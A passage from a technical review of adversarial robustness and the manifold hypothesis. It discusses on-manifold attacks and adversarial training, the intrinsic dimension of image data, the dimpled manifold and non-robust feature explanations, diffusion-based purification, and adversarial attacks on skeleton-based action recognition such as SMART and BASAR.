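The flat patch adds further uncertainty on EMNIST. Rotating a digit by a few degrees moves it along a curve in image space, but its 50 nearest neighbours differ from it in many ways at once, so the patch may not contain the direction of a small rotation. Any movement along the true manifold that the patch misses is counted as distance from the manifold. *On-manifold projected gradient descent* (2024) approximates class manifolds more rigorously and uses non-linear projections onto them.

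In the main experiment, the patch passes through the original image, so that image lies on the estimated manifold by construction. To check this weakness, Stutz and colleagues also centred the patch on the average of the 50 neighbours. Regular adversarial examples were still clearly separated from ordinary test images on FONTS, EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A defender can't use this calculation to detect adversarial examples, because it requires the clean image as well as the adversarial one.

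We can also tell, without a model of the manifold, that some adversarial greyscale digits lie off it. Some background pixels are black in every image, so an attack that brightens one of them produces an image that could not have come from the data. Datasets of photographs rarely have pixels that are the same in every image, so this argument does not apply to them.

The evidence that regular adversarial examples leave the manifold is therefore good for small greyscale images, and best for FONTS. It provides very little support for the nearness assumption, because the distances were close to the maximum the perturbation size allows. BEAT cites the paper for nearness, but that support comes from the perturbation budget rather than from the attack itself.

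### Making adversarial examples on the manifold

In an on-manifold adversarial example, the original label must remain the most probable one. For an image with label y, a classifier f and the real data distribution p, Stutz and colleagues require two things of the altered image x':

$$f(x') \ne y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y \mid x') > p(c \mid x') \;\text{ for every other class } c$$

To find such examples, they perturb the latent code, the list of parameters from which the decoder makes the image. If z is the code of the original image, the attack looks for a small change ζ that raises the loss:

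$$\max_{\|\zeta\|\le\eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big)$$

On FONTS, the decoder can be the program that made the data. For the other sets, Stutz and colleagues trained a generative model called a VAE-GAN. It has an encoder, which compresses an image into a latent code, a decoder, which turns the code back into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell the decoder's images from real ones. The decoder's loss is

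$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,\|x-\mathrm{dec}(z)\|_1 - \log \mathrm{dis}(\mathrm{dec}(z))\big]$$

The first term penalises differences from the original image, and the second penalises images that the discriminator classifies as fake. Another penalty on the encoder pushes the distribution of latent codes towards a normal distribution.

The probabilities in the definition are unknown for real images, so the attack cannot check them. Stutz and colleagues instead trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. A decoder trained only on 8s should produce only 8s, so they assumed that the label stays the same wherever the attack moves in its latent space. They had to tune the models individually, setting the weight λ on accurate reconstruction to 2.25 for the digit 8 and 5.6 for the digit 1.

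The attack found errors on the manifold. With the true generator of FONTS, the on-manifold perturbations were shifts, rotations and similar transformations of the letter, whereas regular perturbations looked like noise. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the on-manifold perturbations were also recognisable changes to the image wherever the VAE-GAN modelled the class well. With a good VAE-GAN, on-manifold examples were about as close to the flat patches as ordinary test images.

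FONTS gives the clearest evidence that on-manifold adversarial examples exist, because its decoder cannot produce anything outside the manifold. Some labels may still be doubtful, since FONTS includes rotations of 90 degrees and an H on its side looks much like an I with serifs. If a network classifies such an image as an I, that may be the more probable label, in which case the image does not meet the definition of an on-manifold adversarial example.

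For the other datasets, the examples lie on the manifold of the VAE-GAN, which can differ from the data manifold. The difference is visible on Fashion-MNIST and especially on CelebA, where many of the altered faces do not look realistic. A classifier's mistake on an unrealistic face is weak evidence that it would make mistakes on real ones.

On-manifold examples were considerably harder to find than regular ones. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* reports a similar difference for CIFAR-10. Its experiment restricted PGD either to a local linear model of the manifold or to the directions perpendicular to it. The perpendicular attack found adversarial examples much closer to the original image than the attack along the manifold, and only slightly further away than an unrestricted attack. The attack along the manifold had to make a visually meaningful change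 to an image of a plane before it was classified as a bird.

### On-manifold robustness and test error

Stutz and colleagues regard on-manifold robustness as essentially generalization, because on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary classifier errors. If they are right, networks with lower test error should also be harder to attack on the manifold.

As Stutz, Hein and Schiele enlarged the training set, test error fell together with the on-manifold attack's success rate, which is the share of correctly classified test images on which the attack succeeds. The link was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs produced less faithful images. It also held for networks without convolutional layers and for two L2 attacks. The relationship was nearly linear with the L2 version of PGD and curved with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

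The attack's success rate still differs from the test error, and the ratio between them depends on where the errors are. Suppose a latent space has six coordinates that run from 0 to 1, the data is spread evenly over it, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1. If the network errs whenever the rotation coordinate exceeds 0.99, its test error is 1% and the attack succeeds on about 10% of the other images, which is about 10 times the test error. If the errors instead fill a cube of width 0.1 in the middle of the space, the test error is one in a million and the attack succeeds on about 7 images in 10,000, which is about 700 times the test error.

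In the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, test error and the attack's success rate fell together on manifolds with few dimensions. With many more dimensions, an attack can multiply the error rate by a much larger factor, as it did on the 500-dimensional sphere, so a low test error doesn't guarantee that on-manifold adversarial examples are hard to reach.

### Training on on-manifold examples

If on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, training on them should reduce test error. Stutz and colleagues call this on-manifold adversarial training. It has the same form as the usual kind, but the attacker now changes the latent code of each training image:

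$$\min_w \sum_n \max_{\|\zeta\|\le\eta} L\big(f_w(\mathrm{dec}(z_n+\zeta)),\, y_n\big)$$

where w stands for the network's weights. The attack searches for images that are difficult for the network but could be real data.

On-manifold adversarial training considerably reduced test error on FONTS when it used the true generator, especially when the network had few training images. Much of the benefit remained on FONTS when learned VAE-GANs replaced the true generator. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs were worse.

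Stutz and colleagues also tried a version without a generative model, in which the attacker chooses a shift, shear, scaling and rotation of the training image. This brought the benefit back on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and it worked better than random transformations of the same kind. That comparison matters because the true generator gives a network images that it would not see in ordinary training, and these would probably help somewhat even if no attacker had chosen them.

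Later methods have tried to avoid the VAE. *Improving Model Generalization by On-manifold Adversarial Augmentation in the Frequency Domain* (2023) replaces the latent code with wavelet coefficients because of the computation and special techniques that VAEs require. Wavelet coefficients describe an image as a sum of localised patterns at different scales, and most of the coefficients are close to zero for natural images. The method computes an ordinary PGD perturbation and projects it onto the manifold that the coefficients define.

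### Regular robustness and the amount of training data

The success rate of regular attacks barely changed as the training set grew and test error fell, except under regular adversarial training, where the success rate was related to test error. Stutz and colleagues conclude that regular robustness and generalization need not conflict, though both vary with architecture and training method.

Part of this evidence is weak. Against the networks without convolutional layers, the attacks' success rate stayed near 100% whatever the test error, and a rate that high cannot show whether one network is somewhat more robust than another. The L2 attacks are a better test because they succeeded less often, and their success rate also stayed roughly constant as test error changed.

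Stutz and colleagues got less clear results from black-box attacks, which they built against a separate network trained on 10,000 images. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, success rates that had been 80% or higher could drop to 10% or lower, and the results varied widely between networks.

On FONTS, regular adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much training data as ordinary training to reach the same test accuracy. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the directions that attacks take, because the network has to learn to ignore patterns that never occur in real images as well as learn the task. Since more data can close the accuracy gap, they see no fundamental conflict between robustness and accuracy.

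Stutz and colleagues also dispute an argument by Tsipras and colleagues, who constructed a data set in 2018 on which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. One of its features agrees with the label most of the time, and many others are only weakly related to it. Together the weak features identify the label almost perfectly, but a small L-infinity perturbation can shift all of them to values typical of the other class. Stutz and colleagues reply that the perturbed input belongs to the other class under the data distribution, so it is not an adversarial example by their definition.

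The reply works for the constructed data, where anyone can calculate the probabilities, but it is harder to apply to photographs. If an attack shifts many faint statistical cues in a picture of a cat, people still see a cat, but nobody knows which label is most probable under the true distribution.

### Later tests of the generalization claim

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, ran similar experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a set of much more detailed photographs. They trained some networks in the ordinary way and others on PGD examples, on examples from a generative model's latent space, or on both. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images.

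| Data | Ordinary training | Regular adversarial training | On-manifold adversarial training | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.82% | 98.73% | 98.63% | 98.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.80% | 80.72% | 78.93% | 79.21% |
| ImageNet | 74.72% | 73.31% | 78.10% | 77.96% |

On-manifold training improved accuracy only on ImageNet. It made almost no difference on MNIST and lowered accuracy by nearly 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10. These results count against any general claim that on-manifold training improves generalization, but Stutz and colleagues had already found that the benefit shrinks as the generative model gets worse.

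The quality of the generative model may also explain the ImageNet result. Xiao and colleagues took their ImageNet settings from an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which used images with a known generative model. If they also used its images, the decoder would have matched the data unusually well. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the study by Lin and colleagues judged that it confirmed earlier findings about on-manifold and off-manifold robustness for natural images.

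The results more consistently support the separation between the two kinds of robustness. On MNIST, a network trained on PGD examples kept 95.51% accuracy against PGD but only 15.53% against the latent-space attack. One trained on latent-space examples kept 96.78% against that attack but only 2.11% against PGD. A network trained on both kinds kept about 96% against either attack. On ImageNet, training on both gave 37.86% accuracy against PGD, compared with 0% for ordinary training, and higher accuracy on unaltered images.

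Xiao and colleagues explain the separation with a model in which the data follow a Gaussian distribution. Let λ be the variance of the data in some direction. In a simplified version of the problem, regular adversarial training acts as if it multiplied that variance by

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{L\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{L\lambda}}$$

where L is now a penalty on large perturbations. With L = 100, a direction with variance 1 grows by about 2%, while one with variance 0.01 grows to 2.6 times its size. Regular adversarial training therefore prepares the network mainly for changes in directions where real data hardly vary. Training on latent-space examples enlarges the directions of high variance instead.

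Experiments by Xiao and colleagues also seem to contradict the finding that on-manifold examples are harder to obtain. They restricted an L2 attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier to the 500 directions in which the images of a class vary most, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 12%. Accuracy was 22% when they used the 500 directions of least variation, and about 5% when the attack was unrestricted. They treat the high-variance directions as an approximation of the manifold and conclude that on-manifold attacks are more powerful than off-manifold ones.

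The conclusion depends on that approximation. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that a class of CIFAR-10 photographs has about 10 to 20 dimensions, so a flat space of 500 dimensions includes many images that could not be photographs of that class. The dimpled manifold experiment used a local model on the same set of photographs and found that the shorter attacks were off the manifold. Both results can be correct, since an attack may favour directions of high variance overall and still leave the much thinner manifold around a particular image.

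Researchers still debate whether robustness and accuracy conflict. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) cites theoretical work that supports the view that they do, and cites Stutz and colleagues as opponents of it. *Generalist++* (2025) treats the trade-off in adversarial training as a problem to mitigate. Such a trade-off is compatible with the FONTS experiments, because developers usually cannot simply double the size of their training set.

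## Photographs and generative models of them

A program generated the FONTS letters from a few known parameters, but no such program exists for photographs. To test whether an adversarial photograph lies on the data manifold, researchers must first learn a model of that manifold from examples, and the answer depends on the model. The manifold's number of dimensions is easier to estimate, because this requires only the distances between photographs.

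### How many dimensions photographs have

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of seven image sets, meaning the number of variables needed to describe the images. If data have d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r of a point grows like r to the power d. In high dimensions, the twentieth-nearest neighbour is therefore hardly further away than the nearest. The estimate at an image x comes from the average logarithm of the ratios between these distances:

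$$\frac{1}{\hat d(x)} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i<k}\ln\frac{r_k}{r_i}$$

where r_i is the L2 distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour and k is the number of neighbours used. When the distances are nearly equal, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is high. An average over all images (of the inverses) gives the figure for the data set.

An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Pope and colleagues estimated that the manifold of ImageNet photographs has 26 dimensions when they used three nearest neighbours and 43 when they used twenty. The corresponding estimates were 13 and 26 for CIFAR-10, and 7 and 13 for MNIST. Even with 43 dimensions, only about 0.03% of the squared length of a random step from an ImageNet photograph would lie along the manifold.

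"The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning" tests its formula for estimating dimension on pictures of one dog breed generated by BigGAN, a network whose latent code has 128 entries. All but ten entries were fixed, so the pictures had at most ten dimensions, and the estimates settled near ten. This is good evidence that the formula works on realistic images that form a manifold, but it doesn't show that real photographs form one. The formula also tends to underestimate the dimension when there are few images.

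Pope and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish two dog breeds in generated images. The classifiers needed more training images when the intrinsic dimension was higher, but the number of pixels made almost no difference. By contrast, Haldar and colleagues found that adding grey borders to digits made classifiers easier to fool. Accuracy seems to depend on the dimension of the manifold, while robustness also depends on how much empty space surrounds it. This fits Stutz and colleagues' finding that generalization and regular robustness are separate.

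### A separate manifold for each class

A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but a handwritten 8 can probably vary in more ways than a 1. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) applied the same estimator to each class separately. The estimated dimension varied widely between classes on five of six data sets, including ImageNet, but not on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They propose the union of manifolds hypothesis, that image data lie on several disconnected manifolds of different dimensions, and an image's class roughly indicates which manifold it belongs to.

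Brown and colleagues test for gaps between the classes by using a limitation of generative models. GANs and VAEs turn a random latent code into an image through a continuous function. They prove that if the latent codes form one connected set, the generated images do too. If the real classes are disconnected, a single model must therefore produce some images that belong to none of them, and a set of smaller models, one per class, should do better with the same amount of computation.

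Brown and colleagues compared generated images with real ones using FID, a standard score where lower is better. Separate models improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Dividing the training images among the models at random made the scores worse than those of a single model, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain. On SVHN, the differences were within the noise. Separate models did much worse on CIFAR-100, and Brown and colleagues attribute this to having too few images for each of its hundred classes.

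The test did not include ImageNet. It also can't distinguish a true gap from a narrow bridge that contains hardly any real images, since either would make a single model less efficient. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) still relies on these experiments as the evidence that a union of manifolds fits common image datasets better than a single manifold.

On-manifold adversarial examples would be easier to label if the data manifold had gaps between classes. If no path along it leads from cats to dogs, an attacker who stays on the manifold of cats can't change the true label. But the manifold of a single generator trained on both classes does contain a path from cats to dogs, which passes through images that are off the data manifold.

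### Attacks in the latent space of a generator

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, avoided the mismatch between generator and data by changing the data. They trained StyleGAN, a generative network, on 69,480 photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories. For each photograph, they searched for the latent code w whose image g(w) looked most like it. These reconstructions replaced the photographs in the training set and in a test set of 7,200 images. The new data set, On-Manifold ImageNet, lies exactly on the generator's manifold.

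Their regular attack was PGD with 50 steps and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Their on-manifold attack also took 50 steps but could change each entry of the latent code by up to 0.02. Dual manifold adversarial training combines both kinds of example:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \left\{\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i)+\delta),y_i\big) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i+\lambda)),y_i\big)\right\}$$

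The table gives the accuracy of networks with the same architecture after four kinds of training. The last column shows accuracy on the original test photographs, without any attack.

| Training | Reconstructions, no attack | Under PGD | Under latent-space attack | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 67.21% |
| Regular adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% | 71.08% |
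| On-manifold adversarial | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% | 73.88% |
| Dual manifold | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% | 74.72% |

As on the smaller images, each kind of training gave little protection against the other kind of attack. On-manifold training also improved accuracy on the original photographs, so its benefit was not limited to StyleGAN's own images. Dual training helped against some attacks not used in training. Under an attack that adds artificial fog, for example, accuracy was 31.78% after dual training and 19.76% after regular adversarial training.

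The ImageNet accuracies without an attack that Xiao and colleagues reported for the same four kinds of training match these to the last digit, so their row is not independent evidence that on-manifold training helps on photographs. The result also comes from data chosen to fit the generator.

The ordinary network misclassified almost every image under the latent-space attack, but it had already misclassified a quarter of the test images without any attack. When errors are that common in a space of many dimensions, almost every point can have an error nearby, as on the high-dimensional sphere. The labels are also less certain than with the class-by-class decoders of Stutz and colleagues, because a single StyleGAN covers all ten categories and so, by the argument of Brown and colleagues, can also produce images between them. A latent change of 0.02 may be too small to reach such images, but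 this is an assumption of the attack.

A newer attack keeps the pixel budget and uses a model of the manifold to choose the direction. In *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, an operator P replaces the perturbed image with a similar one that lies closer to the manifold of natural images, and the attacker maximises

$$L\big(S(P(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

where S is the attacker's own network. Changes that P removes can't raise the loss, so the attack concentrates on those that P leaves in place. The aim is to find perturbations that also fool other networks. Stronger generative models can bring the image closer to the manifold but need more computation. A natural candidate for P is a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps.

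### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, offers a geometric explanation of why such small perturbations fool a network. Early in training, the decision boundary moves very close to the image manifold. Later it bends into shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. A short step perpendicular to the manifold is then enough to cross the boundary. According to Shamir and colleagues, training favours such a boundary because a steep gradient in the perpendicular direction lets it separate neighbouring images with only gentle bends.

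Shamir and colleagues compared PGD attacks along and perpendicular to the manifold on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it) to build a flat local model of the manifold around each test image. The table shows the mean L2 distance at which they found adversarial examples.

| Data | Dimensions of the local model | Unrestricted | Perpendicular | Along the model | Along ÷ unrestricted | Same ratio for a random gradient |
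|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The last column shows how much of the difference arises just because the model has fewer dimensions than the image space. The classifier is roughly linear close to the image, so an attack restricted to a k-dimensional model needs a step ‖g‖/‖g∥‖ times as long as an unrestricted one, where g is the classifier's gradient and g∥ is the component of g along the model. For a gradient in a random direction in n dimensions, this ratio is about √(n/k).

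On ImageNet and MNIST, the measured ratio is below that value, so the networks were more sensitive to changes along the modelled manifold than they would be if their gradients pointed in random directions. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the networks were more sensitive to perpendicular changes than the number of dimensions explains. The experiment supports the claim that adversarial examples mostly leave the manifold, but gives little evidence that training makes networks especially sensitive to perpendicular changes.

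For ImageNet, the model of the manifold was also poor. The autoencoder was trained only on goldfish and white sharks, and the average L2 distance between its reconstructions and the original photographs was 38.8, about 260 times the length of the average adversarial perturbation. The paper also reports a mean squared error that would imply a distance of about 4, which is still 26 times that length. The local model had 3,584 dimensions, compared with the 26 to 43 that Pope and colleagues estimated for the whole data set, so many steps along it probably left the true manifold.

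Evidence about the training process comes mostly from small examples. In one, a flat two-dimensional sheet of data lies at height 0.5 in a three-dimensional space, and the boundary moves towards the sheet and then forms dimples. Melamed and colleagues later showed that when a flat sheet passes through the origin, gradient descent never changes the first-layer weights perpendicular to it. The height of 0.5 matters because it gives every input the same nonzero third coordinate, so training can change the weight on that coordinate. But a fixed offset lets training change the weights of a flat sheet's classifier in only one perpendicular direction, even if there are thousands. If the manifold of photographs is curved, training might change the weights in more of these directions.

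On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then stopped falling. This is consistent with the dimpled manifold model, but it does not show the shape of the boundary.

### Perturbations that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, and scale it to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of 1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

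$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature is called non-robust if it fails the second condition for every positive γ. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns both robust and non-robust features. An attacker can reverse the non-robust ones with changes that people don't notice.

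To test this, they perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabeled it as that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63.3% when the new classes were random. When every class always changed to the same other class, relying on the visible content would have led to consistently wrong answers, but accuracy was still 43.7%, well above the 10% expected from guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the two figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The perturbations must have contained information that also helps to classify real images.

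Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that some of this information was robust. In the version with random classes, robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The version with fixed classes does not have this problem, because its robust features point to the wrong label.

Shamir and colleagues explain the result without such features. Suppose the first network's boundary runs a distance ε below the cat images. The attack pushes these images down by 2ε, to the other side of the boundary, and gives them a new label. A second network trained on the displaced images will place its boundary slightly above them, roughly where the first network had it. The second network then classifies unaltered cat images correctly, because they lie above its boundary.

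The experiment with relabelled images therefore doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would use perturbations that move images across the first network's boundary but contain no useful information about the classes. If displacement alone is enough for the second network to learn, it should learn from these perturbations too.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations for CIFAR-10 that made one network choose the target class while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still gave the right answer. With perturbations limited to 8/255 in L-infinity norm, the attack fooled its intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. PGD fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A fresh network trained on the relabelled images learned the wrong labels from the visible content rather than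 from the perturbations, and reached just 2.5% accuracy on real photographs with correct labels. The same training with PGD perturbations gave 23.7%.

This result counts against the simplest version of the dimple explanation, because Nakkiran's perturbations also crossed the first network's boundary. The second network seems to learn useful information only if the perturbation points in a direction that other networks use too. Shamir and colleagues call this transfer between networks their main open problem. Ilyas and colleagues explain it by arguing that networks trained on similar data will pick up the same non-robust features.

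Their explanation does not cover every adversarial example either, and in reply to Nakkiran they said that they had never claimed it did. Nakkiran built a data set of nearly black and nearly white images with random noise in every pixel and 10% of the labels wrong. A classifier could tolerate changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, but a network trained to fit even the wrong labels could be fooled on almost every test image with changes of 0.01. The network was vulnerable because it overfitted. The noise extends in every direction, so there are no spare dimensions for dimples, and no fragile feature predicts the label.

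For photographs, however, both explanations can apply to the same perturbation. Suppose that cats and dogs lie on two parallel sheets at heights of 0.02 and −0.02, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 in height. Height is perpendicular to both sheets and predicts the class with about 98% accuracy. Lowering a cat by 0.04 moves it four standard deviations off the cats' sheet and gives it the typical height of a dog. It does not reach the dogs' sheet, because it still looks like a cat in every other respect. The perturbation therefore leaves the manifold and also changes a feature that predicts the class. Shamir and colleagues likewise consider the two explanations complementary and associate non-robust features with off-manifold directions. A direction in which the data never vary could not predict anything, so measuring how photographs vary along successful perturbations would help show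 how much each explanation covers.

Later work has complicated both explanations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested non-robust features, obtained by attacking ordinary classifiers, in self-supervised learning, where networks learn from images without labels. The non-robust features were largely useless there, while robust features remained useful, so the paper describes non-robust features as shortcuts specific to a way of training.

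Salvatore and colleagues compared published CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that the set of images a classifier labels with high confidence has fewer dimensions in the more robust ones. In the most robust networks, that set still had about 150 or 250 dimensions, depending on the method, far more than natural images have. The correlation fits the idea that networks are vulnerable because they extend their classes in too many directions, but it doesn't show how those directions arise. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) still calls the existence of adversarial examples an open problem.

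### Pushing an input back to the manifold

If most adversarial perturbations leave the manifold, a defender can try to return each input to it before classifying. Suppose the manifold M is flat around a clean image x, and let Π be the projection onto it. The attacker's perturbation has one part along the manifold and one perpendicular to it, and projection removes only the perpendicular part:

$$\delta = \delta_\parallel + \delta_\perp, \qquad \Pi(x+\delta) = x + \delta_\parallel$$

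If the whole perturbation is perpendicular to the manifold M, projection removes it and the classifier receives the original image. If the whole perturbation lies along M, x + δ is already a point of M, so projection leaves it unchanged and the classifier still makes the same error. Projection also leaves points of M unchanged when M is curved, because each is its own nearest point on M.

An adaptive attacker maximises L(f(Π(x + δ)), y), where Π projects onto the data manifold. This objective has the same form as the one in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*. If the projection is perfect, changes perpendicular to the manifold no longer affect the loss, so the attacker searches along the manifold and every attack becomes an on-manifold attack.

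Limiting an attacker to a local model of the data manifold makes attacks harder but may not make them visible. In the ImageNet experiment of Shamir and colleagues, an attacker limited in this way needed a mean L2 perturbation of 0.849, compared with 0.149 without the limit. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, 0.849 changes each value by about half of one of the 255 brightness steps. Even perfect projection onto that model would therefore leave adversarial examples whose changes nobody could see, although a model with fewer dimensions would probably require larger changes.

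Two early defences used learned models for this purpose. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), Defense-GAN trains a GAN to restore clean images, and PixelDefend uses an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented both, in whole or in part, along with other defences that had obfuscated gradients. If a restoring step is hard to differentiate, an attacker can run it as normal to compute the output, then compute the gradient as if the step had returned its input unchanged. This approximation is reasonable because a good restoring step changes the image only a little.

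Diffusion models revived the approach. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds a moderate amount of random noise to an input to drown out the adversarial pattern, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and restore a natural image. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the content of the photograph.

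At practical levels, noise does not hide a perturbation from someone who knows its direction. Suppose an attacker changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or about 0.03, and the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. In any one pixel, the noise is eight times as large as the perturbation. But the whole perturbation has an L2 length of 1.74, and the noise in that direction still has a standard deviation of only 0.25, so the perturbation shifts the image by seven standard deviations. To reduce the shift to one standard deviation, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.74 in every pixel, when the whole range from black to white is only 1. The defence therefore depends on the diffusion model discarding the perturbation, and an adaptive attacker can search for a pattern that the model keeps.

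On-manifold changes may well survive purification by a diffusion model. A photograph with slightly different colours is still a plausible photograph, so the model is unlikely to restore the original colours. The DiffPure paper identifies colour changes as a weakness of the method. Adding noise may move an on-manifold adversarial example out of a small region where the classifier makes errors, but it may also move a clean image into such a region.

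The DiffPure paper reports much better robustness than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution set of celebrity faces. Its tests included AutoAttack and attacks that compute gradients through the diffusion process. *DiffAttack* argues that existing adaptive attacks had struggled because gradients can vanish or explode over the many denoising steps, storing those steps takes a lot of memory, and the random noise changes the result from run to run. It presents an attack designed to overcome these problems and reports that the attack succeeds against diffusion purification.

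Purification time also grows in proportion to the number of diffusion steps, which makes the method too slow for real-time use, according to the DiffPure paper. Later versions guide the denoising to keep the restored image closer to the input. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that these guided methods still lacked basic recommendations for configuring and evaluating them.

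## Skeletal motion and the BASAR attack

Nobody can write down the manifold of photographs, but human movement obeys some simple rules, such as that bones keep their length and knees don't bend forwards. Anyone can check a recorded movement against such rules without training a generative model. Diao and colleagues based the BASAR attack on these rules, and the BEAT paper cites BASAR to support its assumption that adversarial motions lie close to the motion manifold.

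### Why small changes to a motion are visible

A skeletal motion is a sequence of frames, each listing the 3D positions of the body's main joints. With a common skeleton of 25 joints, a frame has 75 numbers and a motion of 100 frames has 7,500. Wang, He and colleagues note in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (2021) that a skeleton has fewer than 100 degrees of freedom, while an image has thousands. This makes it much harder for an attacker to hide a change to a motion.

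Suppose a forearm is 25 cm long. If an attacker moves the wrist 2 cm directly away from the elbow, the forearm becomes 8% longer, and if the change differs from frame to frame, the bone seems to stretch and shrink. Timing matters as well. At 30 frames per second, moving a joint by 1 cm in a single frame changes its acceleration in that frame by

$$\frac{2 \times 0.01}{(1/30)^2} = 18 \text{ m/s}^2$$

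which is almost twice the acceleration due to gravity. A slow sway that also reaches 1 cm, but takes a second to go back and forth, adds at most 0.4 m/s². An L-infinity budget on the joint positions treats the two changes alike, but a viewer would see the first as a twitch and probably miss the second.

The earliest attacks on these classifiers already took the body into account. *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2019) introduced CIASA, the first attack on graph networks that treat a skeleton's joints as nodes and its bones as the links between them. It is designed to keep the altered skeleton plausible and its movement coherent over time. *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020) set out three conditions for a change that people would not notice and could reproduce: bone lengths stay roughly the same,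 joint angles change little, and the motion's speed stays within limits.

Wang and colleagues then proposed SMART, a white-box attack that penalises unnatural dynamics. It minimises a weighted sum of two losses. One falls as the classifier moves away from the correct label, and the other measures how different the altered motion q̂ would look from the original q:

$$L_p = 0.3\left(0.6\,\|q-\hat q\|^2 + 0.4\,\|\ddot q-\ddot{\hat q}\|^2\right) + 0.7\,\|B(q)-B(\hat q)\|^2$$

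The two dots stand for acceleration. B is the list of bone lengths, which the attack compares frame by frame. The loss leaves out velocity because matching position, velocity and acceleration together constrained the search too much.

To find out which terms mattered, Wang and colleagues showed viewers motions from four versions of the attack. Viewers found the full version the most natural, followed by position with acceleration, position alone, and position with bone length. Penalising changes in bone length therefore helped only when combined with the acceleration term. When viewers preferred SMART to the version that limited only position, SMART had generally moved the joints further. In a separate test, viewers who saw the original and altered motions side by side failed to notice a difference 81.9% of the time.

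The distance between two lists of joint positions is a poor guide to how strange the altered motion looks. A motion with an added twitch is close to the clean motion in L2 distance but improbable, because almost no real recording would contain that twitch.

### How BASAR searches

SMART needs the gradients of the classifier it attacks. When Diao and colleagues transferred its adversarial motions from one classifier to another, the success rate of untargeted attacks ranged from 0.41% to 99.33%, depending on the classifiers and the data. BASAR needs only the predicted class. Given a motion x, it tries to solve

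$$\min_{x'}\ \|x-x'\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x')\ne C(x),\quad x'\in M$$

where C is the predicted class and M is the manifold of natural motions. In a targeted attack, C(x') must be one particular class.

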